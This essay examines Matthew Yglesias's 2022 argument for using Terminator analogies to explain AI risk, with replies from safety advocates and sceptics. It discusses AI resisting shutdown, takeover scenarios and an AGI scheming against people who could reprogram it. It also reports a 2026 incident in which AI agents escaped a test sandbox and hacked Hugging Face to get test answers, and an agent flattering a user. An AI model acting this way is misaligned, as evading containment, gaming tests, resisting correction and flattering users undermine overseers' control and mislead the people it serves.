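# Matthew Yglesias's case for Terminator analogies in explaining AI risk

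## What Yglesias argued in 2022

Matthew Yglesias is an American political writer who publishes Slow Boring, a newsletter mostly about US politics and policy. On 12 April 2022 he published an essay there, *The case for Terminator analogies*, on how to explain the danger of advanced AI to people who have never thought about it. He argued in the subtitle that Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, is "a decent introduction to the AI risk problem", but the films' killer androids are not. A student who wanted a career in AI safety had complained to him that hardly any of his peers at a top school knew the subject existed. Yglesias also had in mind an interview with the journalist Kelsey Piper, who disliked the comparison, and a post by a writer called skluug, who defended the comparison after hearing the interview.

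### The films and the basic terms

*The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) are action films about time travel. In the story's near future, Skynet, an AI that runs US defences, starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. A few people survive and resist. Skynet sends an android, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, into the past to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to the resistance's leader, and the resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet sends a more advanced android to kill the leader, John, as a boy, and the resistance sends a reprogrammed android of the older type to protect him. Sarah and John also set out to prevent anyone from building Skynet. Nearly all the screen time goes to chases and fights, and the audience learns of Skynet's decision to start the war only from a few lines of dialogue.

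The debate about the films uses some terms that do not appear in them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can, rather than one narrow task such as playing chess. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The alignment problem is how to build a very capable AI whose goals and behaviour are what people intend. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. For example, a machine for curing diseases and a machine for winning wars would both fail if someone turned them off.

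An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligent system will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that a system that capable with the wrong goals would cause human extinction. Safety advocates are people who think AI could cause a catastrophe and try to persuade others to act on that risk. Sceptics think that fear of an AI takeover is misplaced or distracts from other harms. Making the Terminator comparison means telling an audience that the danger from advanced AI resembles what Skynet does in the films.

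### Two accounts of Skynet's motive

Yglesias quotes a speech from each film, and the two speeches explain the war differently. In *The Terminator*, Reese tells Sarah that the defence computers were new and powerful, that people trusted them to run everything, and that they then became intelligent. The system came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and "decided our fate in a microsecond: extermination". Yglesias reads this as a story about instructions. People want such a system because it thinks faster and better than they do, so they cannot fully follow what it is thinking or why. They tell it to eliminate threats, and it concludes that everyone is one. Reese mentions no such instruction, but Yglesias's inference is a natural one to make about a defence computer. On this reading, Skynet is misaligned from the moment it starts to reason, without being provoked.

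In *Terminator 2*, the reprogrammed android gives a different account. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, takes over strategic defence from human commanders and learns "at a geometric rate". On 29 August it becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Yglesias points out that in this version the humans really are a threat, since Skynet cannot achieve its goals if it is dead. This is an example of instrumental convergence, though he does not use the term. Almost any goal would have given Skynet a reason to resist being switched off, and it attacks Russia only as a means of doing so.

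The two versions call for different fixes. A better definition of "threat" might have saved the world in the first film. It would do little in *Terminator 2*, where the problem is that Skynet won't let anyone correct it, and where the android's account contains no sign that Skynet meant harm before its operators tried to shut it down. Yglesias finds the *Terminator 2* version a bit more sympathetic to the AI but otherwise treats the two as one problem. Part of his argument, however, depends on the second film alone. If people learn that a system may be dangerous only after it is running, they may be too late to disable it. So they have to think about the design of a dangerous AGI before they build one, possibly by accident.

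### From Skynet to public policy

Yglesias expects some people to misunderstand a comparison between AI risk and the Terminator films. Someone who saw the films once, twenty years ago, remembers a strong android in a leather jacket with a shotgun. If told that *The Terminator* is about catastrophic AI risk, that person will hear a warning about shotguns and, in his words, "understandably think I'm an idiot". Yglesias therefore says that anyone making the comparison has to state clearly that the relevant part is the largely offstage one, in which a computer decides to launch a nuclear war.

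His next step concerns reach. He grants that neither film treats the subject as well as *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that set out the danger at length. But most people will never read it, and Yglesias confesses that he "kinda skimmed it" himself. Millions have watched the films, and they watched them for the very action scenes that have nothing to do with alignment. As a claim about reach this is hard to dispute. It sits awkwardly with the condition he has just attached, though, because the people he hopes to reach mostly remember the wrong part of the story. What they already share with the speaker is a name and a mood, and the speaker has to supply the rest. (He also counts it in the films' favour that they annoy the AI researchers who dismiss the risk.)

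The most original part of the essay is about geopolitics and draws on *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003). In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor believes she can avert the war by destroying the research programme that leads to Skynet, but in *Terminator 3*, she has only delayed it. Yglesias considers this realistic because the large, well-funded American military competes with the militaries of Russia and China, and all of them are secretive and afraid of falling behind, so sabotage can set a project back but won't make any of them stop.

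Yglesias argues that a law against AI research wouldn't work either, since an American ban would hand the lead to China. He also thinks we can't rely on building a prohibition on harming people into every machine, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, because armies will want machines that can kill. In his view, the only remaining option is to solve the technical problem of making a safe superintelligent AGI, and he closes by calling for "a positive research program".

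Yglesias adds this conclusion himself, since nobody in the story as he tells it attempts such a research programme. The closest thing to an aligned machine on screen is the reprogrammed android that guards John. Yglesias mentions it in his plot summary but doesn't use it in his argument.

### The treaty option

The step from "sabotage and a national ban both fail" to "build safe systems first" works only if there is no other option, and several readers saw one in William Gibson's Sprawl trilogy, which Yglesias had cited. In these science-fiction novels, which began with *Neuromancer* in 1984, the Turing Police stop anyone from creating an AGI. Yglesias asks how one would set up such a force, and answers that adopting the rule would be unilateral disarmament for the United States. One reader in the Slow Boring comments replied that Gibson's arrangement is an international treaty with hard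 limits on advanced AI, comparable to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and with an enforcement body in Switzerland. The reader proposed banning superhuman AI instead of trying to make it safe, and added that secrets are hard to keep these days.

The reader is right about the logic. Yglesias shows that a country that stopped alone would lose ground, but not that rivals could not stop together, and a treaty exists to avoid unilateral disarmament. His argument also needs the premise that the great powers could not reach such an agreement or could not check that the others were keeping it. His description of secretive, somewhat paranoid military establishments gives that premise some support, but he never argues for it. Another reader, who also suggested a treaty, remarked that arms control had worked well only until certain leaders decided that breaking the agreements did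 not matter. A further comment recalled that in *Neuromancer* the AI gets out of its confinement anyway.

That second reader had started from a different difficulty, which seems to me the more damaging one for Yglesias's own proposal.

Yglesias reads *Terminator 2* as showing that a safe design has to come first. It is hard to see how anyone could manage that while China and Russia are building AI too, because if rivalry is strong enough to defeat a ban, it also puts whoever slows down to get the design right at a disadvantage.

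Some safety advocates have since accepted his premise and drawn the opposite conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a 2026 proposal centred on a joint system of AI regulation with China. In its scenario, the US government realises in the late 2020s that it cannot control events while the race continues, and its analysts warn that China will carry on if America slows down alone. This is almost exactly the dilemma Yglesias described in 2022, but the plan responds to it by seeking an agreement with China. Bensinger and colleagues also put their hope in an aggressive policy response, because they expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to end in extinction. Neither text proves that a treaty would hold, but both show that a person can accept everything Yglesias says about military rivalry and Skynet without accepting his remedy.

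### The sample conversation

Yglesias also wrote a sample of small talk that uses the comparison. A man asks another what he does, and the other says he is an AI safety researcher whose team develops and tests ways to keep highly intelligent future computers from pursuing goals destructive to humanity. The first man asks whether that is like the Terminator. "Basically!" says the researcher, but without the androids. His team worries about the part where people build Skynet to defend the country and it decides that humanity is the real threat. When the first man says this sounds weird, the researcher agrees but says the films raised a serious issue. He adds that Sarah Connor's plan would not work, since nobody can kill every computer scientist in the world, and that people need to build powerful systems that are safe and can "preempt dangerous misaligned ones". He then recommends Bostrom's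 book.

In the exchange Yglesias describes, the listener brings up the film and the researcher doesn't take offense. This is easier to defend than opening a lecture with Skynet. The researcher drops the androids and admits that his worry sounds strange, but he keeps the idea of a system that people built for a sensible purpose and that turns on them in pursuing it. Yglesias thinks the exchange conveys the issue intuitively and distinguishes it from other concerns grouped under AI ethics, such as biased algorithms or lost jobs. The second claim is stronger, because a listener who has heard the comparison to Skynet is unlikely to think the researcher is worried about biased hiring software.

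The conversation leaves out some of what Yglesias found valuable in the films. The researcher uses the motive from *The Terminator*, in which the machine misjudges who the enemy is, but doesn't mention the attempt to switch it off. The listener therefore doesn't learn about instrumental convergence, or why people cannot simply wait and pull the plug. He may well think that a more careful order to Skynet would have been enough. The researcher also doesn't dwell on the word "preempt", which implies that the safe AI will be strong enough to stop other people's AI. A stranger at a party might question that.

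### *The Caves of Steel*

Yglesias adds that if public understanding matters, people could invest in new popular fiction that supplies more reference points, and that the stories need not be didactic. His example is a film of *The Caves of Steel*, Asimov's 1954 detective novel, in which a human policeman works with a robot. Asimov's robots obey the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law; and must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

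Yglesias knows that researchers do not regard the Three Laws as a solution, and he quotes a passage that explains why. The hard part is turning a moral precept into code, and the wording of the laws hides this difficulty. A robot that took the clause about inaction strictly would have to intervene against the smallest risk of the slightest harm, and would disrupt all of human life. If it took the clause loosely, it would need some way to determine when the clause applies and how far. The stories rely on human good sense for this, which nobody knows how to program.

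This failure is what appeals to Yglesias. A hit film featuring the Three Laws would give journalists an occasion to explain what is wrong with them, and people who had gone to see a detective story would end up reading about the alignment problem. Researchers could then describe their work as the search for a version of the laws that would work. Audiences would thus learn that the film got the main thing wrong, whereas with Skynet he wants them to learn that the film got it right.

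A reader objected that Hollywood had already made such a film. *I, Robot* (2004) was a hit with the Three Laws at the centre of its plot, and the reader guessed that most people first heard of them there. Yet in 2022 Yglesias was still writing about a student whose peers had never heard of alignment. This counts only slightly against the proposal, because in 2004 few people worked on alignment and *Superintelligence* would not be published for another ten years, so there was hardly anyone to write the articles that were supposed to follow the film. The example does suggest that the articles matter more than the film, and that without them audiences remember the laws but don't learn that they fail.

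### How sure Yglesias was

Yglesias made his case hesitantly. He was "not really sure" whether he agreed with the student that public ignorance was a serious problem, and he said more than once that the value of mass communication about AI risk was not obvious to him. His recommendation was conditional throughout. To the extent that broad awareness is important, he argued, safety advocates should worry less about whether a story gets the technical side right. He said the films "pose the right general question".

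He had asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, for an essay on how *The Terminator* depicts AGI risk, and he ended by joking that it agreed with him. A reader in the Slow Boring comments gave the model nearly the same prompt and got an essay against using science fiction to assess the risks of AGI.

### His later writing on AI

Yglesias has written about AI many times since. In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) objected to dividing people into "doomers" and "optimists". He wrote that few safety advocates say humanity is doomed, and that most of their opponents are really sceptics about superintelligence, who expect AI to be one more Silicon Valley product. He again used a comparison, this time the more mundane one of electricity regulation. An unregulated electricity market would pollute and kill on a large scale, he argued, but nobody calls the people who want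 to regulate utilities "electricity doomers".

By February 2026, Yglesias was finding it hard to write his own columns. In *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block*, he described an idea for a column about how more talented people might become teachers if AI reduces the demand for office workers. The idea stopped making sense to him when he considered how much further AI would change things in the meantime, and he concluded that almost every policy question beyond the short term turns into an argument about where AI is going. The economist Brad DeLong replied in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession* that these systems are "our tools, not our masters" and that giving up helps nobody.

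In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (10 September 2026), Yglesias reduced the safety advocates' thesis to two claims, that AI will accelerate in a transformative way and that this carries a nontrivial chance of human extinction. A reader had asked whether an international agreement to slow AI down would wreck the economy. Yglesias addressed the economics but explicitly set aside governance, which his readers had pressed him on in 2022.

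The free portions of these three posts do not mention the *Terminator* films. Yglesias came closest to them on 14 September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly resigned over the danger of extinction. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) complained that opponents of regulation dismiss the worry by tracing it to science-fiction authors and filmmakers. He replied that it is "extremely normal and intuitive" to suspect that a superior non-human intelligence would be dangerous, whether alien or machine. This reply defends the intuition behind Skynet without naming it, and it differs from the 2022 essay in using fiction as a sign of how common the fear is.

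In 2022 Yglesias wished that the problem were "legible to more people". In 2026 he wrote that Coxon had made it a lot more legible by quitting, as ordinary people would expect someone with such beliefs to do. Fortune (2026) said the warning might be the first about AI to break into the mainstream, and partly credited a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public could now refer to a real case of AI going rogue, whereas in 2022 Yglesias could offer only films.

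## Why many safety advocates reject the comparison

The interview Yglesias had in mind took place in March 2021 on The Weeds, a policy podcast from Vox. He played a clip from *Terminator 2* about Skynet and the attempt to switch it off, then asked his guest, the journalist Kelsey Piper, whether AI getting out of control and threatening humanity was "for real". Piper replied that she didn't think AI risk looked much like *Terminator*. She thought stories in which "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns had damaged work on the problem, because anyone who pictures it that way will find the subject ridiculous. She offered the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison.

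The writer skluug, a self-described "internet rando", then wrote the answer Piper might have given and posted it on a forum where many safety advocates discuss strategy. Skluug's answer was that yes, apart from the time travel, this might really happen, and hardly anyone is trying to prevent it. Skluug argued that the case for worry needs only two claims, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. The same claims make rogue AI a believable subject for a film.

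Yglesias had already narrowed his question to the film's premise, so skluug's reply about the premise fits it better than Piper's reply about the film as a whole. But Piper was also thinking of listeners who had just heard the clip, and she and other safety advocates have several reasons for not wanting those listeners to think of Skynet.

### Whether Skynet hates people

Piper's complaint about loathing was familiar by then. In a 2018 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the writer and podcaster Sam Harris set aside the "cartoon fear" of machines that turn "spontaneously malicious". Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator on every article about AI, and that nobody sensible expected computer chips to start wanting to harm people for no reason. His colleague Nate Soares recalled in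 a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), that a news article had quoted him making fun of such pictures right next to a picture of the Terminator.

skluug replies that the films contain no such hatred. In both of the speeches that explain the war, Skynet attacks because it regards people as a threat, which makes it a case of instrumental convergence, and Schwarzenegger's android kills without any emotion at all. Critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, where a machine makes a passionate speech calling humanity a plague. The computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* is closer to Skynet, since it turns on its crew when they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission.

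skluug is right about the scripts, and some of the critics didn't know them well. One person who often explains AI risk to newcomers admitted in the forum discussion to having repeated the usual complaints about Skynet before seeing *Terminator 2*, and to being rather embarrassed after watching it. But this is also a problem for Yglesias's case. If people who work on the subject remember a malice that isn't there, casual viewers probably do too. Telling them to think of the offstage part of the story won't correct the mistake, because the motive they misremember is in that part. The films also give Skynet no goal beyond defence and survival, so a viewer can easily take its self-preservation for an instinct.

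Another problem with the offstage part is that Skynet fights back after it becomes "self-aware". In his Google talk, Soares complained that people confuse intelligence with consciousness. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the primary concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. A system that plans well in pursuit of the wrong objective is dangerous whether or not it is conscious. Yglesias doesn't separate the two. He wrote in Slow Boring that the question about Skynet was whether its learning at a geometric rate and its self-awareness were plausible. Viewers who conclude from the film that the danger depends on self-awareness may feel safe as long as no machine seems conscious.

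### Androids and a war that people can win

Yglesias's stipulation about the androids addresses part of the complaint about them. Commenters on skluug's post said that the films place the danger in robot bodies when it comes from intelligence itself. A speaker can answer this by saying at once that the worry is Skynet, not androids with shotguns.

The same commenters objected to the war, and the stipulation doesn't answer that objection. In *The Terminator*, the human resistance is about to win in 2029, which is why Skynet resorts to time travel. Even without the android, the story shows a superintelligence losing to guerrillas. One commenter said there would be no robot war because people would lose at once to a misaligned superintelligence. Another expected something more like everyone dropping dead at the same time from a toxin that tiny drones had secretly delivered. A third complained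 that the films spend three hours undermining the message for every ten minutes of lip service to it.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, made the point with a story at the start of his book *Smarter Than Us*. Skynet, frightened by another AI, sends a Terminator to destroy it. The target is a program on a small laptop in a university IT department. As the Terminator is about to shoot the laptop, a message appears on the screen: "Spare me and I can help your master." The program has no body or weapons, but it has started to bargain, a cleverer move than any the machines make in the films.

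skluug accepted that the films mostly leave superintelligence out, and guessed that this was because there would be no story if people stood no chance. In that case, skluug argued, the accurate correction is that the real danger is "worse than Terminator". This is a good answer to someone who wants to know how bad things could get. It doesn't help a listener who wants to know what to do, because the film suggests remedies such as courage, a good leader, or keeping computers away from the missiles. None of these would stop the program on the laptop.

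In a follow-up post, skluug called the omission of the robots the most glaring hole in the first post. skluug conceded that people are likely to remember a humanoid robot trampling on skulls, when they ought to be picturing researchers at work on a technical problem, but still preferred a crude picture to none. skluug reasoned that any particular route to an AI takeover is improbable, and that proposing one leads to arguments about whether nanotechnology or superhuman persuasion is possible, while everyone can at least visualise a robot army.

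### Slower catastrophes

Some safety advocates don't expect a sudden attack. In 2019 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote a Vox article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." He based it on two scenarios from *What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). In one, machines get better at delivering what people can measure, which increasingly differs from what people want, until humans can no longer steer society. In the other, training produces influence-seeking systems that eventually come into conflict with humans.

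Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion, the kind a start-up founder uses on investors or a campaigner uses on members of Congress. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out the error in the comments, and Christiano agreed. Christiano had meant power over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and he said this second scenario "really is more like Terminator". Matthews had also misremembered the film as one in which a company builds Skynet to slaughter people. He later thanked skluug for the criticism, admitted that he had not seen *The Terminator* in a while, and promised to be clearer about the meaning of "influence".

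So half of the evidence for the headline came from a misreading. The scenario of gradual loss still stands, and it is a bigger problem for Yglesias's argument than the androids are. Christiano thought that people could probably build systems that avoid killing anyone, for instance by having them act so that people who watched videos of the results would find them acceptable. Those videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. He complained that much discussion of AI safety is about how to stop an AI from "killing everyone", and that people who see the problem this way become optimistic about solutions he considered totally inadequate. The Skynet story encourages this view. Its disaster is a nuclear war, which nobody could miss, and an audience that has learned to watch for a Skynet might be reassured by a system that behaves politely while people lose control.

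The two scenarios are closer in time than they sound, though. Christiano told Shulman that he expected a robot takeover soon after the gradual failure, perhaps within about a year. He focused on the earlier period because it was the last in which anyone could have done something. On that view, Skynet's attack is a fair picture of the end, but people would need to act before it. Yglesias drew a similar lesson from the failed attempt to pull the plug on Skynet, but in his version the warning sign is a machine that visibly alarms its operators.

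Another researcher, Wei Dai, worried even about Christiano's more careful stories. Dai listed several other ways for AI to go wrong, including propaganda so powerful that it drives people effectively insane, and warned that readers of a vivid account of one danger easily end up thinking only about that danger. This concern applies even more to a blockbuster film. But Dai's list also included the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, which Dai called "still quite plausible".

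### Mickey Mouse and the broom

The alternative to the Terminator comparison that safety advocates mention most often is "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a segment of Disney's *Fantasia* (1940). Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Soares used the example in his Google talk and again in a 2018 *Nautilus* interview, *Scary AI Is More Fantasia Than Terminator*. The speaker in *1hr talk intro to AGI safety*, a lecture for scientists and engineers, opened by calling *The Terminator* the wrong movie and "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" the right one.

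Soares explained the flood by treating the broom as a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. That expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. If the broom already puts this at 99.9%, another pail of water might raise it to 99.95%, since there could be a leak, or "full" could mean slightly above the brim. The score leaves out the floor, which Mickey also cares about. So although filling a cauldron looks like a modest task, a program that maximises this score always has a reason to fetch more water.

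Mickey then tries to stop the broom and can't. Soares considered this realistic too, since instrumental convergence gives the broom a reason to resist. An off switch is hard to add. The operator must be able to use it, and the system must have no incentive to press it or to stop anyone else from pressing it, but should have an incentive to keep it working. One proposal is to adjust the score so that the broom's expected score is the same whether or not anyone presses the switch. The broom then leaves the switch alone, but it would also approve an update that deleted the switch as useless code. In 2017 Soares knew of no method that met all the requirements.

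The broom story offers a better lesson than Skynet does, without malice, androids or missiles. It is also nearly the same story. Yglesias reads the first *Terminator* as being about a machine that carries an instruction too far, and in the second the machine resists when people panic and try to stop it. The broom does both. The lecturer who had dismissed *The Terminator* later told the audience that even an AGI with the goal of curing cancer would have reason to seem well behaved while "scheming to eliminate" the threat from people able to reprogram it.

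*Fantasia* is also a flawed analogy. The worst that happens is a flood, which the sorcerer fixes when he comes home, and that ending is no more accurate than the resistance's victory in the Terminator films. Mickey also gets to choose the broom's goal. Soares told Nautilus that Mickey had successfully "aimed" his system, whereas nobody yet understood how to aim a highly capable system at any particular goal. He thought this problem was more important than choosing the right goal. He compared AI training to natural selection, which favored human ancestors who had offspring but produced people who use birth control. By 2025 he was describing the danger on the podcast Clearer Thinking as indifference, which neither the broom nor Skynet illustrates well. The systems use the world's resources for their own ends, and people die "as a side effect".

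Older tales have the same limitation. AISafety.info's *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment?* lists King Midas, genies and golems as illustrations of getting what one literally asked for, and Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* treats such stories as warnings about the hubris of trying to control the world by describing what one wants. The field's own example, an AI that turns everything into paperclips, can also mislead. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* objects that the usual telling, in which the machine takes a request for paperclips too literally, gives readers a misconception about AI safety. A superintelligent system would know what the person meant, but it would be difficult to make it care.

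The comparison to Philip Morris draws attention to companies and their profits, which Skynet's story hardly touches, and people can accept it without believing in anything strange. But cigarettes can't make plans or resist a recall, as a dangerous AI might. Skluug complained that listeners would not know what an AI version of Philip Morris looked like, or whether it was a big deal. That criticism seems fair when the risk is human extinction, though the comparison may suit other harms from AI.

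### Honesty and the choice of audience

skluug suspected that none of these details was the main reason for rejecting the comparison. Safety advocates know that people find *The Terminator* silly, they don't want people to find AI risk silly, and so they say the two are unlike. The embarrassment is real enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to BBC's *How 1984’s The Terminator predicted our AI fears*, has admitted that his own wife teases him about "the Terminator and the robot army".

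In the first post, skluug called this reasoning "fundamentally dishonest", though motivated rather than deliberately deceptive. Skluug argued that a speaker in a good-faith discussion should care first about whether the message is true. Skluug also considered the reasoning short-sighted. People find the plot silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity, which is the part the speaker believes. A listener who is told that the danger is nothing like *Terminator*, and then hears a description that sounds exactly like it, will feel confused or misled. Skluug advised admitting with good humour that the idea sounds crazy, and then sticking to it.

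One commenter replied that many conversations never reach good-faith discussion. Busy people decide within moments whether an idea deserves their attention, and engineers and policy staff, many of them already sceptical, are quick to dismiss one that looks silly. The film resembles the real concern in some ways and differs in others, so a speaker can honestly stress the differences. The comparison also invites the suspicion that the speaker got the worry from the film. Another commenter, who later disowned the comment, doubted that extinction was what made the plot seem silly. People think that nobody would be foolish enough to build such a thing, and the films don't explain why anyone would. Yglesias answers this with his account of rival militaries that are afraid to stop, though he had to take it partly from *Terminator 3*.

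In the follow-up post, Skluug called the passage about dishonesty "too idealistic", since likeness is subjective and a short pitch can't convey everything, and agreed that "AI risk" had been too broad a label for a claim about extinction from misaligned AI. A narrower version of the charge is still sound. Someone who thinks AI might wipe out humanity misleads people by answering "no" when asked whether it really might, but not by explaining what the film gets wrong.

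Skluug and the commenter still disagreed about audience. The engineers and officials the commenter had in mind matter most if a small number of specialists can solve the alignment problem. Skluug thought solving it might take public money on the scale of green energy subsidies, or even the Apollo programme, and that a democracy wouldn't spend that much without a message the average citizen could follow. As a precedent, skluug cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who said that the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, together with news of a comet hitting Jupiter, had coincided with political support for asteroid defence. Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating this with other risks. Skluug also conceded that public interest in climate change had followed agreement among experts, which didn't yet exist for AI.

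As skluug pointed out, the two audiences are hard to keep apart because experts have families and go to parties. Some may avoid the field because they can't explain it in those settings without sounding odd. Yglesias's sample conversation shows this situation, and the Terminator comparison suits it much better than it would suit a briefing for officials.

### The science-fiction objection in 2025

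Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public, in 2025, with a large online supplement. Their view on honesty is close to that of skluug's first post. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, they reject the advice to talk about deepfakes, lost jobs or AI-assisted terrorists instead of the danger one fears. They argue that listeners notice when speakers argue from concerns they consider secondary, and that the remedies for those problems won't stop a superintelligence. Soares, who had been meeting elected officials since mid-2023, reports that people "concerned about AI" raised the danger of terrorists at one dinner, and an elected official answered that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping out humanity, perhaps within three years.

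The anecdote weakens the old assumption that officials need a tamer message than the public, although officials who come to such dinners are not typical and the people recalling it were promoting a book. The supplement also quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but thought it prudent to guard against the worst case.

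The two authors speak frankly about extinction, but they still don't favor the Skynet comparison. On the supplement's page *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?* they advise readers not to anchor on fictional AI, since real AI probably won't resemble it. They argue that science fiction writers are neither prophets nor "anti-prophets". H. G. Wells described an atomic bomb in a 1914 novel. He had the general idea, though his bomb burned for days instead of exploding all at once. When Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt about such weapons in 1939, Roosevelt could have dismissed the warning as something out of Wells, but luckily he didn't.

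This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a danger must be imaginary because it has been in a film, and a speaker can give it without defending any scene in *The Terminator*. It doesn't refute Yglesias, who never offered the films as evidence. He wanted a familiar example, and few people know *The World Set Free*. The book also has its own extinction story, and its authors' notes on the ending discuss artificial ribosomes, the protein factories of cells, and ways of extracting hydrogen from stars for fuel. An AI that could do these things would easily defeat a human resistance, but a reader new to the subject would find them harder to believe than a computer that launches missiles.

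## Why sceptics blame the films for the fear

Sceptics who object to the Terminator comparison think the danger isn't real, and that people believe in it because they have seen it at the cinema. One example is the article Yglesias set out to answer in 2022, BBC News' *Why Terminator*. It appeared in 2019, in the week *Terminator: Dark Fate* opened, and reported that researchers at Cambridge, Facebook and Amazon feared the film would mislead the public about AI.

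### The case in 2019

The article compares the films to *Jaws*, which gave many people a fear of sharks that the science doesn't support. Edward Grefenstette, then a research scientist at Facebook, said an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". He said people who worry about AI imagine a machine with general abilities that escapes its makers' control, whereas recent progress had all been in "very specific skills within controlled domains". Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who had just left Amazon, thought "computers and statistics" would be a better name for much of what people call AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning behind modern AI, also disliked the films. He said superintelligence was very far off and that there might be fundamental obstacles to getting much beyond human intelligence.

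Joanna Bryson, who led an AI group at the University of Bath, was more concerned that the fear leaves out present harm. She said AI was already helping people to destroy democracies and corrupt economies. The article's examples are the facial recognition used against Uighurs in China, bots that manipulate elections, and deepfake videos. Bryson wanted the press to stop treating AI as something found on Mars and to print pictures of the cubicles where people develop it. Yudkowsky had also complained about the Terminator pictures, but Bryson's reason was that AI is "just a technology that people use to do things". A story with a machine as its villain makes it easy to forget the people who chose to build and use the machine.

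The BBC reporter granted her point, then asked whether anyone would have clicked on the article without its photo of a killer robot.

### Yglesias's reply

Yglesias agreed that narrow AI and AGI are very different, and that nobody expects a Go program to declare war on humanity. He called the article's remarks about bodies a red herring. Bengio had said that the best systems of the day couldn't even control the body of a mouse, but Skynet does its damage with missiles, which a computer can obviously fire. Yglesias thought the open question was whether an AI could improve as fast as Skynet does. He observed only that computers had made very rapid progress before and that AI seemed to be making it now.

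One of Yglesias's examples from the spring of 2022 was a program that had beaten eight world champions at bridge, which is the kind of specific skill Grefenstette had in mind. Another was PaLM, a language model from Google. Yglesias couldn't think of a practical use for it but saw it as a step towards more general abilities.

PaLM turned out to be a better guide than the article's claim that AI systems struggle to excel at more than one task. That claim is badly out of date, as even a sceptic's column shows. In R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), Steven Greenhut describes consulting an AI agent about buying a vehicle, a personal dispute and a book he had written. The agent flattered him about the first two and was wrong about the book. He also quotes Bengio, who by September 2026 was warning that AI could already hack and persuade well enough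 to do people serious harm.

Lawrence's description of AI as statistics may still be accurate, but it doesn't establish what a system can do. Bengio suggested only that there might be fundamental obstacles, and there still might be. Grefenstette's conclusion was too strong even for 2019. The narrowness of progress up to then was a reason to think AGI wasn't close, but it wasn't evidence that AGI would never arrive. According to the same article, researchers were unsure how far AI would get in the next five years.

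### Whether annoyance is evidence

Yglesias also wrote that the annoyance of "complacent AI researchers" was good evidence that worried researchers should embrace the films. This holds only if sceptics are more likely to complain about a useful comparison than a misleading one, and there is little reason to think they are. Someone who doesn't believe in a danger will dislike an inaccurate picture of it at least as much as an accurate one. If *Jaws* annoys a shark biologist, that doesn't show that the film is a decent introduction to sharks.

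The inference also ignores half of the people who complain, such as Piper, Yudkowsky and Soares, who are not complacent but were annoyed by the comparison too. If anything, their annoyance should count for more, because they want the public to understand the danger and have tried to explain it. Some of the BBC's sceptics also saw value in the film. Lawrence said it might make people think about what future wars will look like, and Bryson said it was good to get people thinking about autonomous weapons.

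The complaints do support Yglesias on reach. Researchers would hardly bother to object to the films if the public didn't have them in mind.

### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026 people had a real event to compare with the films. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into computer systems. It had relaxed the usual safeguards and cut the models off from the internet, except for an internal service that fetched software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system, but Hugging Face did not know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own.

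One reader commented under Hugging Face's notice that this was "literally the plot of terminator 2". Another said it was *Terminator 3*, which is closer, since in that film Skynet is software spread across ordinary computer networks. In *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, Kellman and Bahr (2026) reported for the Associated Press on 26 July that "Skynet Day" had become shorthand for 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. They quote nobody who used the phrase, so it is hard to tell how far it had spread. They also say that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

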